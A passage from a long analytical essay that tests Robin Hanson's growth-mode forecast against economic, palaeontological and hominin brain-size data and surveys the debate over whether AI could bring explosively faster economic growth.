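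### What the shortfall means for the 6.3-year mode

The 6.3-year figure conflicts with the data even if the transition is assumed to come later. If its midpoint moves from 2020 to 2060 and the other parameters stay the same, the CES curve matches the observed 2.9-fold rise between 2000 and 2025, but it gives only a fivefold rise between 1950 and 2000, when De Long's figures show a tenfold one. Whatever the midpoint, the curve has growth speeding up during these decades, while measured growth peaked in the 1960s.

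Twenty-five years is a short time in a transition that lasts more than four centuries in the model. Hanson treats swings of 500 to 1,500 years as noise, and his simpler curve misses the medieval low by almost as much as the CES curve misses 2025. Roodman also points out in Coefficient Giving's article that other slowdowns in history each ended with a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. The shortfall therefore does not refute a 6.3-year mode, but that figure was extrapolated beyond anything measured, and the later data do not independently support it.

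Hanson's own 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum fits the later record better. It describes output as approaching a steady doubling time of about 15 years, and finds little evidence in the data that growth had recently been accelerating. In the CES model, growth should have risen from 3.7% to 5.1% a year between 1950 and 2003, the period the essay discusses.

If the observed rate is taken as industry's final rate, the next mode starts from a slower-growing economy, and the speed-up from farming to industry shrinks from 144-fold to about 50-fold. The table shows the forecast for each past speed-up from three starting points. The 90% ranges are calculated the same way as the earlier range of five days to five weeks.

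| Industry's doubling time | Brains to foraging repeated | Foraging to farming repeated | Farming to industry repeated | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years (fitted) | 2.1 weeks | 1.3 weeks | 2.3 weeks | 5 days to 5 weeks |
| 16.5 years (2000–2025, with new goods) | 6 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 3.6 months | 4 days to 1.7 years |
| 19.8 years (2000–2025, as measured) | 7 weeks | 4 weeks | 5 months | 3 days to 3 years |

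The forecast doubling time of about two weeks therefore depends on a growth rate that the world economy has never reached. With observed growth, the same reasoning gives a doubling time of between one and five months. Even doubling every five months would be extraordinary, since the economy would grow about fivefold in a year. But the forecast loses the precision that Hanson found remarkable, because the three past speed-ups are no longer close in size.

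### Telling a finished industrial mode from a new one

In the CES model, a rise in world growth to 11% a year, perhaps because of AI, would complete the Industrial Revolution, because the industrial mode's growth rate approaches 11%. Most people would call such a rise a new economic era. It would also be a break with the industrial mode if industry's final doubling time is about 15 years, as in the 2008 essay.

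The speed of the rise would help to decide between them. With the published parameters, industry completes itself very slowly. Growth reaches 6.6% in 2060 and 7.7% in 2100, and does not pass 10% until the 2240s. A new mode would usually cover the same ground much faster, even if it arrived as gradually as industry did. The figures for new modes below assume a present economy that doubles every 15 years:

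| Cause of the acceleration | Time from 5% to 10% growth, transition power 0.094 | Same, transition power 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry completing itself | about 240 years | – |
| New mode doubling every year | 45 years | 4 years |
| New mode doubling every 3 months | 10 years | 1 year |
| New mode doubling every 2.3 weeks | 2 years | 2 months |

World growth of 10% before 2050 would thus come far too early to be part of the industrial transition as Hanson fitted it. A recovery could, however, bring growth close to that rate for a time. With new goods included, output in 2025 was about a quarter below where it would have been had it followed the CES curve since 2000. If that gap were unused capacity, closing it over ten years would add almost three percentage points to growth, for a total of between 8% and 9%. Growth would then fall back to about 6%, whereas in a new mode it would stay at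 the higher rate.

A completed industrial mode cannot grow faster than 11% a year for long, so several years of 20% growth that were not a recovery from a slump would rule out that explanation. Hanson's test in *Testing My Growth Model* is stricter. It requires the economy to change within five years to doubling every month or faster. Growth that fast would clearly not be industrial, but the test leaves slower accelerations unclassified.

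A rise in annual growth to 11% within a decade or two, followed by a plateau, would be ambiguous. The level would match the old prediction for industry, but the speed of the rise would not. If the industrial mode had reached its full growth rate late and abruptly, its 6.3-year doubling time would be observed rather than predicted, and the forecast doubling time for the next mode would again be about two weeks. If the rise were a new mode, the latest speed-up would be only about threefold, and another of the same size would bring the doubling time to about two years.

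Growth statistics alone could not show which it was. That would require identifying the process behind the rise and measuring how fast it had grown while it was still small. If a broad measure of scientific activity had doubled about every six years since the eighteenth century, that would suggest that industry had finally reached the growth rate of the process driving it. If the source was instead a recent sector that had been doubling every year, 11% growth would probably be an early stage of faster growth, unless that sector had already slowed to the pace of the rest of the economy.

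## Extending the sequence back to animal brains and early hominids

The third speed-up in Hanson's forecast, from animal brains to foraging, is based on evidence from palaeontology. The size of the largest animal brains had been increasing for half a billion years before any economy existed.

### A doubling time for brains

Hanson takes two growth rates from a 1983 paper by the palaeontologist Dale Russell, which treated evolution as exponential growth and asked what that implied for intelligent life elsewhere. Since animals became common in the fossil record about 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal has doubled roughly every 70 million years, and relative brain size has doubled roughly every 50 million. Relative brain size is brain volume divided by the two-thirds power of body volume. Biologists often used that power because they expected brain size to grow in proportion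 to the body's surface area. An animal eight times as heavy has about four times the surface area, so they would expect its brain to be about four times as large.

To recover the size of the brain itself, one multiplies the body back in:

brain size = relative brain size × (body size)^(2/3)

Doublings per million years then add up:

1/50 + (2/3) × (1/70) = 0.0200 + 0.0095 = 0.0295

Brain size therefore doubled about every 34 million years, which gives about 16 doublings, or roughly 75,000-fold growth, over 550 million years. Eleven of the doublings come from larger brains relative to body size and five from bigger bodies.

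The foraging economy doubled about 152 times faster than animal brain size, close to the 144-fold step from farming to industry. This supports Hanson's claim that growth speeds up by a similar factor at each transition. But brain size doubled 16 times, about twice as many times as the foraging or farming economy, which weakens his claim that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. The forecast of a transition in about 2072 is also based on those 16 doublings. Hanson's abstract for the December 2000 version lists only the three economic modes.

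The calculation also combines two records that different animals hold. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* notes that elephants and whales have the largest brains of any living animals, while humans have by far the largest brains for their size. Multiplying the two records describes an animal with a whale's body and a human's relative brain size. By the two-thirds rule, such an animal weighing 100 tonnes would have a brain of about 180 kilograms, whereas the largest real brains, those of sperm whales, weigh about 8 kilograms. If one kind of animal did hold both records at the start, the largest real brain has doubled about 12 times, or once every 47 million years. The speed-up to foraging then becomes about 210-fold, and the date moves from 2072 to the 2030s.

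### Whether brain growth was steady

The largest animals can get larger over time even if animals have no general tendency to evolve larger sizes. Suppose each lineage is as likely to shrink as to grow, but none can shrink below some minimum size. The range of sizes will then widen, and the maximum will rise. Hanson's 2004 essay gives a similar account of animal evolution, in which the typical animal stayed about the same size while the variation increased.

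This kind of spreading does not usually produce a steady exponential. With a fixed number of lineages, the logarithm of the record rises roughly with the square root of time, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If there were sixteen doublings in 550 million years, eight would come in the first 140 million years and eight in the remaining 410 million. By the end, the record would double only about every 70 million years. A constant rate would require something more, such as a number of lineages that kept growing, or consistent selection for size.

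The best evidence on body size comes from marine animals. Heim, Knope and colleagues (2015), in *Cope's Rule In The Evolution Of Marine Animals*, compiled the body volumes of 17,208 genera from the past 542 million years. The mean rose 150-fold and the maximum more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum fell less than tenfold. They found that random drift from a small starting size cannot explain this pattern. Most of the increase came from some classes of animals diversifying more than others, not from persistent selection for larger size within populations.

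A 100,000-fold rise means the largest marine animal doubled in volume every 33 million years or less, about twice as fast as in Russell's figures. Putting that rate into Hanson's calculation shortens the doubling time for brains to about 25 million years and reduces the speed-up to 110-fold, so the order of magnitude is fairly robust.

The maximum size of organisms increased in episodes rather than steadily, according to BioNumbers' *Dates of pronounced jump (~6 orders of magnitude) in maximum size*, a database entry that draws on work by the palaeontologist Jonathan Payne and colleagues. The two big jumps came about 1.9 billion years ago and between 600 and 450 million years ago. Hanson's starting date of 550 million years ago falls inside the later jump, so his average combines the end of that jump with whatever slower growth followed.

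Relative brain size is a separate problem, because the two-thirds rule does not hold. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, fitted brain mass to body mass across 1,504 mammals and found that the relationship is curved even on logarithmic scales. In the largest mammals, brain size changes about 44% less per unit of body mass than in the smallest. Replacing two-thirds with one-half or three-quarters barely changes Hanson's sum, which then gives 33 to 37 million years. But Russell's 50-million-year figure also depends on the rule, and correcting it would require going back to the fossils.

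After allowing for the curve, Venditti and colleagues looked for a long-term rise in relative brain size and found one in only three orders of mammals: rodents, carnivores and, most strongly, primates. In 1997 Hanson had read Russell and the brain researcher Harry Jerison as showing a "somewhat steady" increase in both mammals and birds since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Mammals in general show no such trend. The record for relative brain size could still have risen, since that needs only one fast-evolving lineage at a time, but its pace would then depend on which lineage held the record. Brains grew along more than 80% of the branches of the primate family tree, and bodies along fewer than 65%. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size evolved 23 times faster than the mammalian background rate.

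### The growth of hominin brains

Hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the ancestors of chimpanzees, have left enough skulls to show how the growth of brain size varied over time. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich 2022) combined fourteen earlier studies into a series of 233 skulls covering 3.2 million years. The overall trend is an increase in brain size of about 52% per million years, or one doubling every 1.7 million years.

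That is 20 times faster than Hanson's brain mode and only about seven times slower than the foraging economy. If hominin brain growth counts as a separate mode, two much smaller steps replace the 152-fold step. The 58-year term likewise splits the step from farming to industry in Hanson's sum of exponentials. One could also treat hominin brain growth as part of the transition from one mode to the next. All of hominin evolution took about seven million years, about a fifth of one 34-million-year doubling, so this transition would easily fit the claim that transitions take less time than one doubling of the old mode.

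The hominin trend was also uneven. Gingerich grouped the skulls into intervals of 100,000 years and found that brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, paused until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew again almost to the present. The average rate also depends on the starting date. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a rise from about 350 millilitres in the earliest hominins to 1,499 millilitres in late ice-age humans, or one doubling every 3.3 million years over a span of seven million years.

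In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) matched 285 skulls to estimates of body mass and age, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different family trees and plausible dates. They found that brains grew relative to bodies within each species, at rates that differed between species and were higher in later ones. Neanderthal brains grew fastest. They argue that these results contradict the idea that brains grew in brief bursts separated by long periods without change.

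Part of the disagreement may come from method, because Gingerich pools all the species and does not adjust for body size. A changing mix of species could look like a pause or a burst. But neither result supports a constant rate. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compared four models of hominin brain size relative to body size, including one with a steady trend and one with an accelerating trend. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, the accelerating trend had about 18 times as much support as the steady one. A doubling time of some tens of millions of years may be a fair average for the whole history of animals, but the data look less like a single exponential as they approach the start of the foraging mode.

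### Brain size as a substitute for output

Even if brain size had grown at a perfectly steady rate, it would not be a measure of output. Hanson acknowledges that its growth is "not obviously" a kind of growth in world product, but he includes it because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. Farming and industry both replaced an older way of producing the same thing, and the CES formula describes how one term overtook the other. Nobody can add brain volume to population in this way, and Hanson's table has a question mark for the transition power from brains to foraging.

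Large brains alone were also not enough. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* dates comparable increases in relative brain size among parrots, crows and whales to about 20 million years before the human increase, yet none of these animals started a faster mode. Hanson allows for this by mentioning hands and land, but these cases still make the size of the largest brain a poor indicator of how close life was to the threshold.

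Once the measured quantity can change from one mode to the next, the speed-up depends heavily on what one chooses. Sharov (2006), in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, plotted the size of the functional genome, with repeated sequences left out, against the time when major groups of organisms first appeared. It grew 7.8-fold per billion years, or one doubling every 340 million years. Sharov proposes this as a measure of biological complexity, which is arguably as good a precursor of human technology as the largest brain. The table compares several candidates with foraging's doubling time of 224,000 years:

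| Quantity before foraging | Doubling time | Speed-up to foraging |
|---|---|---|
| Functional genome size (Sharov) | 340 million years | about 1,500 |
| Mean size of marine animals (Heim and colleagues) | 75 million years | about 330 |
| Mass of the largest animal (Russell) | 70 million years | about 310 |
| Relative brain size (Russell) | 50 million years | about 220 |
| Maximum brain size (Hanson's combination) | 34 million years | 152 |
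| Hominin brain size (Gingerich) | 1.7 million years | about 7 |

Hanson had an argument for choosing brains, and nothing suggests that he tried the others and discarded them. But he chose after seeing the economic speed-ups, and there is no theory of which biological quantity a growth mode should track. The match between 152 and 144 is therefore much weaker evidence for a general pattern than a third economic transition would be.

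### The growth of the universe

Some of Hanson's essays extend the sequence back one more step, to the expansion of the universe. In the 2004 essay, the distance between galaxies should double every ten billion years, while the largest brains doubled in size about 300 times faster. The 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum dates the expansion era from shortly after the Big Bang to the first animals, and calls the identification of both earlier eras "very speculative".

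There is little reason to count the expansion of the universe as a growth mode. According to the 2004 essay, the expansion is only now becoming exponential, as dark energy comes to dominate it, so it was not exponential for most of that era. The universe has also existed for barely one doubling time, which is too short to show that the doubling time is constant. The 300-fold speed-up from this expansion to brain growth also depends on measuring the expansion by distance. The volume of space between galaxies doubles three times as often, so measuring by volume reduces the speed-up to about 100-fold.

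Hanson leaves out the billions of years of life before animals because too little is known about its growth rate. Using Sharov's genome figure for that period would split the step from cosmic distances to brains into two steps, the first about 30-fold and the second about 10-fold.

In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson avoids the change of units by using the concentration of energy flow to compare physical, biological and cultural systems. Identifying growth modes with one measure would at least make the speed-ups comparable, although energy flow through a star has no obvious connection with economic output.

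### Why foraging starts two million years ago

The foraging mode starts at two million BC because Hanson's population series begins there, with the genetic estimate of about 10,000 people. The fitted formulas do not produce that date. The 2004 essay describes what grew as the "human niche", the number of people the environment could support given their skills. It adds that individual groups may have grown much faster than the total by killing off other groups and taking their share.

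In Overcoming Bias' *The Growth Groove Game*, Hanson guesses that the cause was new mental abilities that made it easier to pass on useful behaviour through culture instead of genes. This probably required large brains, but he is unsure whether it also required language or large social groups.

Fossils give the date some independent support. Gingerich's first period of brain growth begins two million years ago, and *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* finds an 80% jump in brain size about 1.9 million years ago, when *Homo erectus* and its close relatives appeared. Other evidence points to an earlier start. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* dates the first members of our genus to between 2.5 and 3 million years ago, and *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*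 reports a steep upturn in brain size around 2.5 million years ago.

The foraging mode cannot go back much further than that at the same growth rate. Projecting backward from 10,000 people, halving every 224,000 years, leaves about 2,100 in 2.5 million BC, 450 in 3 million BC and a single person around 5 million BC. An earlier start would not change the doubling time, but it would increase the mode's total growth. A start between 2.5 and 3 million BC gives foraging 11 to 13 doublings instead of 8.9. In the CES model, industry would match that total between the mid-2020s and the early 2050s, instead of in 1996. One reason for calling the next transition overdue therefore depends on where the series begins.

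Brains kept growing long after two million BC, so the brain mode did not end when foraging began. Chu (2024), in *Human brain evolution in a Malthusian economy*, models brain growth and foraging together, with average brain size rising if the cognitive advantage of a larger brain outweighs the energy it uses. On this view, bigger brains and better foraging were parts of one process, and the date separating them is partly a convention.

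### The supposed revolution 50,000 years ago

A change in human behaviour as important as farming would split the foraging mode in two. If, for example, there were a million people 50,000 years ago and faster growth then brought the population to 4 million by 10,000 BC, it would have doubled about every 290,000 years before the change and every 19,000 years after it. The single speedup of about 250-fold from foraging to farming would become two, of about 15-fold and 21-fold. Another speedup of similar size would give the next economy a doubling time of four or five months instead of two weeks.

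Hanson's series has no population estimate between 750,000 and 10,000 BC, so it could not show such a change, and he turned to archaeology instead. The older view was that art, ornaments and more varied tools appeared in a "creative explosion" in Europe about 50,000 years ago. The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a genetic change had made fully modern behaviour possible around that time. In 2000 the anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in "The Revolution That Wasn't" that the change only looked sudden in Europe because people arrived there with habits that had developed elsewhere. They traced modern behaviour back some 300,000 years in Africa, where its elements had appeared at different times and places.

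*Testing My Growth Model* cites this work as support for a single foraging mode. It also cites, for the same purpose, a report that many archaeologists now attribute apparent revolutions to gaps in the record or changing conditions rather than sudden advances in cognition.

Later finds have mostly strengthened the case for early African origins. Excavators at Blombos Cave in South Africa found engraved ochre and shell beads more than 70,000 years old. About 300,000 years ago, people at Olorgesailie in Kenya were using pigments and bringing in obsidian from tens of kilometres away. Paintings in Indonesia that are more than 50,000 years old show that figurative art was not a European invention. An acceleration could still have come later, since such objects are rare before 50,000 years ago and much more common afterwards. A growing population could produce that difference without any change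 in people's abilities.

The archaeological dispute is also only loosely connected to Hanson's model. Behaviour that goes back 300,000 years does not show when growth sped up, so it cannot confirm the smooth acceleration he predicted. A real revolution in behaviour would not necessarily refute a single foraging mode either, because in Hanson's account most great innovations leave the growth rate unchanged. A reliable estimate of how many people were alive 50,000 years ago would test the model much better than beads or spear points.

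## Whether the past modes justify expecting another

Hanson infers the next growth mode from the earlier ones. This assumes that the past transitions were events of the same kind, that at least one more is still to come, and that it will speed up growth by a similar factor. Any of these assumptions could be false. Farming and industry might have little in common, there might be no faster mode, or the next mode might be only three times faster than the present one.

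The three human modes also include only two speed-ups, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson gets a third by comparing foraging with the growth of animal brains.

### What two or three speed-ups can show

Measured in halvings of the doubling time, which Hanson calls "doubles", the two economic speed-ups are 7.9 and 7.2. They look close, but any two numbers may be close by luck. Suppose that speed-ups measured this way follow a bell curve whose centre and width are unknown. If *n* past speed-ups have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the 95% range for the next one is

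*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*),

where *t* is 12.7 for two past cases and 4.3 for three. The multiplier is so large for two cases because two values reveal very little about how widely such values vary.

For the two economic transitions, *m* is 7.55 and *s* is 0.49, so the next speed-up lies between −0.15 and 15.25 doubles. Starting from industry's fitted 6.3 years, that range runs from no speed-up at all to a doubling time of about an hour and a half. Adding the brain case, at 7.3 doubles, narrows it to between half a week and seven weeks. The table also shows two variations, one with industry's observed doubling time and one with the faster brain growth of human ancestors:

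| Speed-ups used | Middle half of the forecasts | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Two economic transitions | 8 to 19 days | 1.4 hours to 7 years |
| The same two, with industry doubling every 15 years | 2 weeks to 5 months | 1 second to over 400,000 years |
| Two economic transitions and largest animal brains | 10 to 17 days | 3.5 days to 7 weeks |
| Two economic transitions and hominin brains | 6 days to 7 months | a few minutes to over 1,000 years |

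A third case that agrees with the other two matters a lot because three cases rarely agree this closely by chance. If speed-ups had a standard deviation of three doublings, so that eightfold differences were common, two of them would fall within 0.7 doublings of each other 13% of the time, but three would do so only 1.5% of the time. The precision of Hanson's forecast therefore depends on the one case that does not measure an economy, and it disappears if hominin brains are used instead of the largest brains.

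The central estimate varies less than the range does. With industry's fitted rate, both economic transitions and the brain case give a doubling time of about two weeks. That is a reasonable choice if a single figure is required, but the data don't justify confidence in it. Hanson's later forecast of doubling "every few months or faster", which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, needs less support from the data.

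### Whether the transitions form one class

A pattern is weaker evidence if someone chose the cases after seeing the data. This objection applies only partly to Hanson, because he did not invent the division into foraging, farming and industry. His draft calls these modes "classic" and cites the economic historian Carlo Cipolla, who described history this way in 1967. Historians divided history into these periods mainly because people lived and worked differently in each. But Hanson did choose how many exponentials to fit and which earlier mode to include, brain growth.

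Others have divided history at different dates. Roodman cites François Meyer, who in 1947 saw upswings in human development at 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. Meyer's list is about as regular as Hanson's, since each gap is roughly two-fifths as long as the one before. If the pattern had continued, another upswing would have come in the early 2010s, when world growth was slowing.

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds breaks in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) around 1650, 1830 and 1930. All three fall within what Hanson treats as a single transition from farming to industry.

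Hanson's definition of a mode also guarantees that every completed mode ended in a speed-up. He counts a lasting rise in the growth rate as a transition but treats declines, such as the fall in output after AD 1, as noise around a steady mode. The pattern would be more informative if a long decline could also have counted as the end of a mode.

A shared cause would be a better reason than similar numbers to group the transitions together. Hanson's own fit suggests that the transitions worked differently, with farming replacing foraging but industry complementing farming. He comes closest to proposing a common mechanism in the opening post of a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, where he describes sets of tools that people use to improve other tools in the same set. He writes that such "storms" of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have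 lastingly changed the world's growth rate. That could explain why growth sometimes speeds up, but not why it should speed up by a similar factor each time.

### Forecasting from past cases or from causes

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished forecasts based on the details of the case at hand (the inside view) from forecasts based on statistics about similar past cases (the outside view). They found that adding an outside view improves accuracy. In a June 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson complained that nearly everything written about a future "singularity", by which he meant a jump to a faster growth mode, took the inside view. He argued that people forget how quickly errors build up when they reason about details, and that they would surely find "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception. He recommended "a wary open mind".

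Yudkowsky challenged this approach later that year. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the exchange, which was mainly about whether a single AI could suddenly improve itself enough to take over the world. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Hanson based his case partly on the past growth transitions, arguing that each had given early adopters less of an advantage over everyone else than the one before.

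Yudkowsky accepted that past statistics beat detailed planning when a new project resembles many earlier ones, but he thought they fail when the causes change. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware's capacity, depends partly on how fast human engineers think, so nobody should expect the same doubling time once machines that think a million times faster do the engineering. In such cases he would reason about the causes and draw only loose conclusions, such as that progress should speed up. He asked why the transitions in Hanson's series had happened, why they had been similar, and whether the same causes were still at work. He also noted that house prices had risen for a long time and then fallen without any deep change in how housing markets work.

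Hanson replied that every comparison leaves out some details, and which ones matter depends on the purpose. For example, a hammer's weight and volume matter if you want to carry it, while its colour and texture matter if you want to hang it on a wall. For a jump in growth, he thought the right concepts were those economists had tested over decades. Yudkowsky answered that applying the word "singularity" to brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came close to assuming the conclusion. He had already called Hanson's examples "the wrong list" because farming set too low a standard. His own precedents were the first self-copying molecules, which could not have been predicted from any earlier trend, and the human brain.

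Hanson's appeal to economics is weaker than it sounds. Economists have tested ideas about investment, innovation and the move from farming to industry, but not his assumption that successive speed-ups come from one distribution. Yudkowsky's method avoids that assumption but gives no numbers. He admitted that he could hardly think of a historical case in which the two methods had given conflicting answers, so neither has a track record on questions like this. Hanson listed, among the points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed, that long-term trends are "suggestive of future events, but not strongly so".

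Yudkowsky later named the underlying problem "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. A commenter had put belief in an intelligence explosion in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never proved right. Hanson's class of past growth jumps gives almost the opposite forecast. Past statistics cannot settle which class is right, so each side can keep answering the other with its own class. Hanson objected that his responses had never consisted only of projecting from past growth jumps, and that what matters is how well grounded each side's concepts are.

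### Whether another transition is still to come

Even if farming and industry do belong to the same series, that series may be over. In the discussion of Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman thinks there is a significant chance that all the episodes of acceleration are in the past. Garfinkel asks how likely a third jump is, given that growth has already jumped twice. He thinks the probability should be above 50%, though it depends on one's starting assumptions.

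Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from very few cases, gives a similar answer. Both completed eras ended in a speed-up, so the rule puts the chance that the present one will too at (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or three in four. This estimate does not correct for the way the definition favours speed-ups, and it gives no date for the next one.

Hanson's confidence is in the same range. He told Yudkowsky there was a quarter to a half chance that the series would not continue roughly as before. His published statements can sound firmer. His 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum says he expects the next discontinuity to be more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson wrote on his blog that the essay put this "a bit too boldly", and that his last draft had said only that another discontinuity "may" come and be just as dramatic.

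The draft acknowledges that the economy may be approaching a physical limit on its size or growth rate. A limit on size is unlikely to rule out the next mode. If that mode lasted eight or nine doublings, it would multiply world product by 250 to 500. Growth of 3% a year would do the same in about two centuries, so anyone who thinks ordinary growth can continue that long already accepts that the economy has room to grow that much. A limit on speed is a more serious objection because it depends on how quickly the new economy could build more of its own equipment, which can't be inferred from past growth rates.

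Roodman points out that ever-faster modes would again imply infinite output, which the growth-mode model was meant to avoid, so limits must eventually end the sequence.

Hanson's figures are close to those of a hyperbolic curve divided into periods of constant growth rate. If output grows by a factor *G* between two transitions and the growth rate rises by a factor *S*, the steps follow a hyperbolic curve with exponent *B* when *S* = *G*^*B*. Output doubled 8.9 times during the foraging mode before the growth rate doubled 7.9 times, and it doubled 7.6 times during the farming mode before the growth rate doubled 7.2 times. These figures give values of *B* of 0.89 and 0.95, and any value above zero implies infinite output in finite time. Dividing a smooth acceleration into pieces would also produce similar growth per mode and similar speed-ups, so these similarities are not separate evidence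 that modes exist.

Hanson does not treat the pattern of past modes as proof, but he thinks it would be a mistake to ignore it just because a doubling time of weeks would strike many people as absurd. At the end of the draft he writes that "similar predictions before previous transitions would have seemed similarly fantastic". A farmer in 1500 who heard that world output would one day double every 15 years would have had nothing in living memory or written history to compare it with.

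One can check how well Hanson's method would have done in the past by applying it to his own figures:

| Forecast made during | Forecast doubling time of next mode | Doubling time in Hanson's model | Forecast date of transition | Date in Hanson's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 1,500 years | 909 years | about AD 1.6 million | 4856 BC |
| Farming | 4 to 6 years | 6.3 years | about AD 3200 | AD 2020 |

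The foraging forecast uses only brain growth. The farming forecast takes its speeds from both earlier speed-ups and its date from the length of the foraging mode. The forecast speeds are close, but the dates are far too late. The success with speeds is partly circular because it restates that Hanson's speed-ups are similar. The world economy has also never sustained a doubling time near six years. Still, a forecaster who dismissed very fast growth as absurd would have been wrong both times. This removes an objection to the forecast of a faster AI mode but isn't evidence for it, since many other fantastic predictions have failed.

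### What is left if the answer is "maybe, maybe not"

Much of the exchange between Garfinkel, Christiano and Roodman is about whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps, but Christiano says that changing his mind on every disputed point would hardly affect his forecast. He thinks history supports only a "maybe, maybe not" about a coming takeoff. He considers this important because many people start from a strong assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. He therefore mostly dismisses arguments that this century cannot be special because most centuries are not, and looks instead at what is happening in technology.

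In Christiano's rough model, growth accelerates at random, on a timescale set by the current growth rate, so each doubling of output carries a significant chance of acceleration. He adds that decades of slowing growth make stagnation more likely than it used to be. He also argues that complicated accounts of past growth give little support to doubts about another acceleration. If revolutions happen for many reasons and nobody can say what the next one will look like, a forecaster knows only that growth sometimes speeds up.

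Garfinkel agrees that a messier history means more ignorance, but thinks ignorance may be correct. He puts less weight than Christiano on extrapolating a smooth acceleration. When something has recently begun to grow much faster, a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits, but he thinks such cases more often turn out to be a one-time change from one state to another. He still concludes that people should have their "seatbelts buckled" whichever history is right.

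Roodman doubts that seeing past growth as a series of jumps rather than a smooth curve should make anyone much less open to extreme growth. Taken literally, his own model puts the chance that output never becomes infinite at about 10^−69, but the data are too poor to justify such certainty. He instead combines the model with a conventional forecast. Even a very small weight on the model then makes extreme outcomes much more likely than under the conventional forecast alone.

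Holden Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that growth has not been constant over the long run. He is answering the objection that predicting transformative AI this century requires very strong evidence because it would break a pattern of constant growth. A history of separate modes also supports his answer, though a bit less strongly than smooth acceleration does. His main reasons for expecting explosive growth come from economic theory, and he thinks they would hold even if the historical pattern did not.

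In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who make extraordinary claims. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will rapidly improve its own intelligence, and distinguishes it in a footnote from weaker economic claims that "merit serious consideration". But the argument about evidence applies to both. An extraordinary claim has a low probability at the outset, so it takes strong evidence to make it credible. Thorstad uses population growth as a warning. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and the hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted in 1960 reached infinity in 2026. But Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

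Karnofsky and Thorstad disagree mainly about which period to use as a baseline. Growth of 30% a year is extraordinary compared with the past century, but another large rise in the growth rate is less so compared with the past ten thousand years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, tries to give weight to both comparisons. In the data Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. According to what Davidson calls the "ignorance story", someone who does not understand what drove those increases should not rule out another, and 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to justify ruling it out.

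The ignorance story doesn't depend on agreement about modes or their causes, so it is harder to refute than Hanson's argument, but it supports a much weaker conclusion. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, a doubling time of about two years and seven months or less. Not knowing why growth changes gives no reason to expect a speed as extreme as Hanson's two-week doubling time in particular.

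### A century of steady growth

Since 1900, income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year. Davidson calls forecasts that extend this trend the "standard story", and gives it more weight for the near future because the recent data are better. Experts in a survey that Davidson cites largely agreed with it. Their average forecast for growth in world income per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average below 5%. But the survey is weak evidence about explosive growth, because it showed the experts data only for the twentieth century, did not ask about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely, and did not mention advanced AI. The experts also rated their expertise at only about 6 out of 10.

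A century of steady growth is stronger evidence against the view that growth accelerates smoothly than against the idea of growth modes. Under smooth acceleration, the growth rate should have kept rising as the economy grew, but world product has doubled three or four times since growth peaked in the 1960s without a lasting acceleration. In Hanson's model, long steady periods are normal, and farming grew at one rate for more than seven doublings before industry replaced it. The recent record does show that the next mode had not begun to affect total growth, but the same was true of industry in the farming economy of 1400.

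*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a rule for predicting when a trend that nobody understands will change. The median forecast puts the next change as far in the future as the last one is in the past. For example, a geyser's having last erupted ten minutes ago suggests another eruption soon. For growth that has been steady since 1900, the median date is about 2150, and the chance of a change before 2100 is 37%. Counting from 1820, when Roodman's figures for steady American growth begin, lowers that chance to 26%. These figures include slowdowns, so the chance of a speed-up is smaller.

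The steadiness is also in dispute. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence that productivity rises by similar amounts each year rather than by similar percentages. A yearly gain of two points is 2% growth when productivity is 100, but only 1% when it is 200. If they are right, percentage growth falls slowly unless something makes the yearly gains larger. A slowly falling rate is a worse starting point for a fast mode than a constant one, though Philippon's earlier paper found that the gains occasionally jump.

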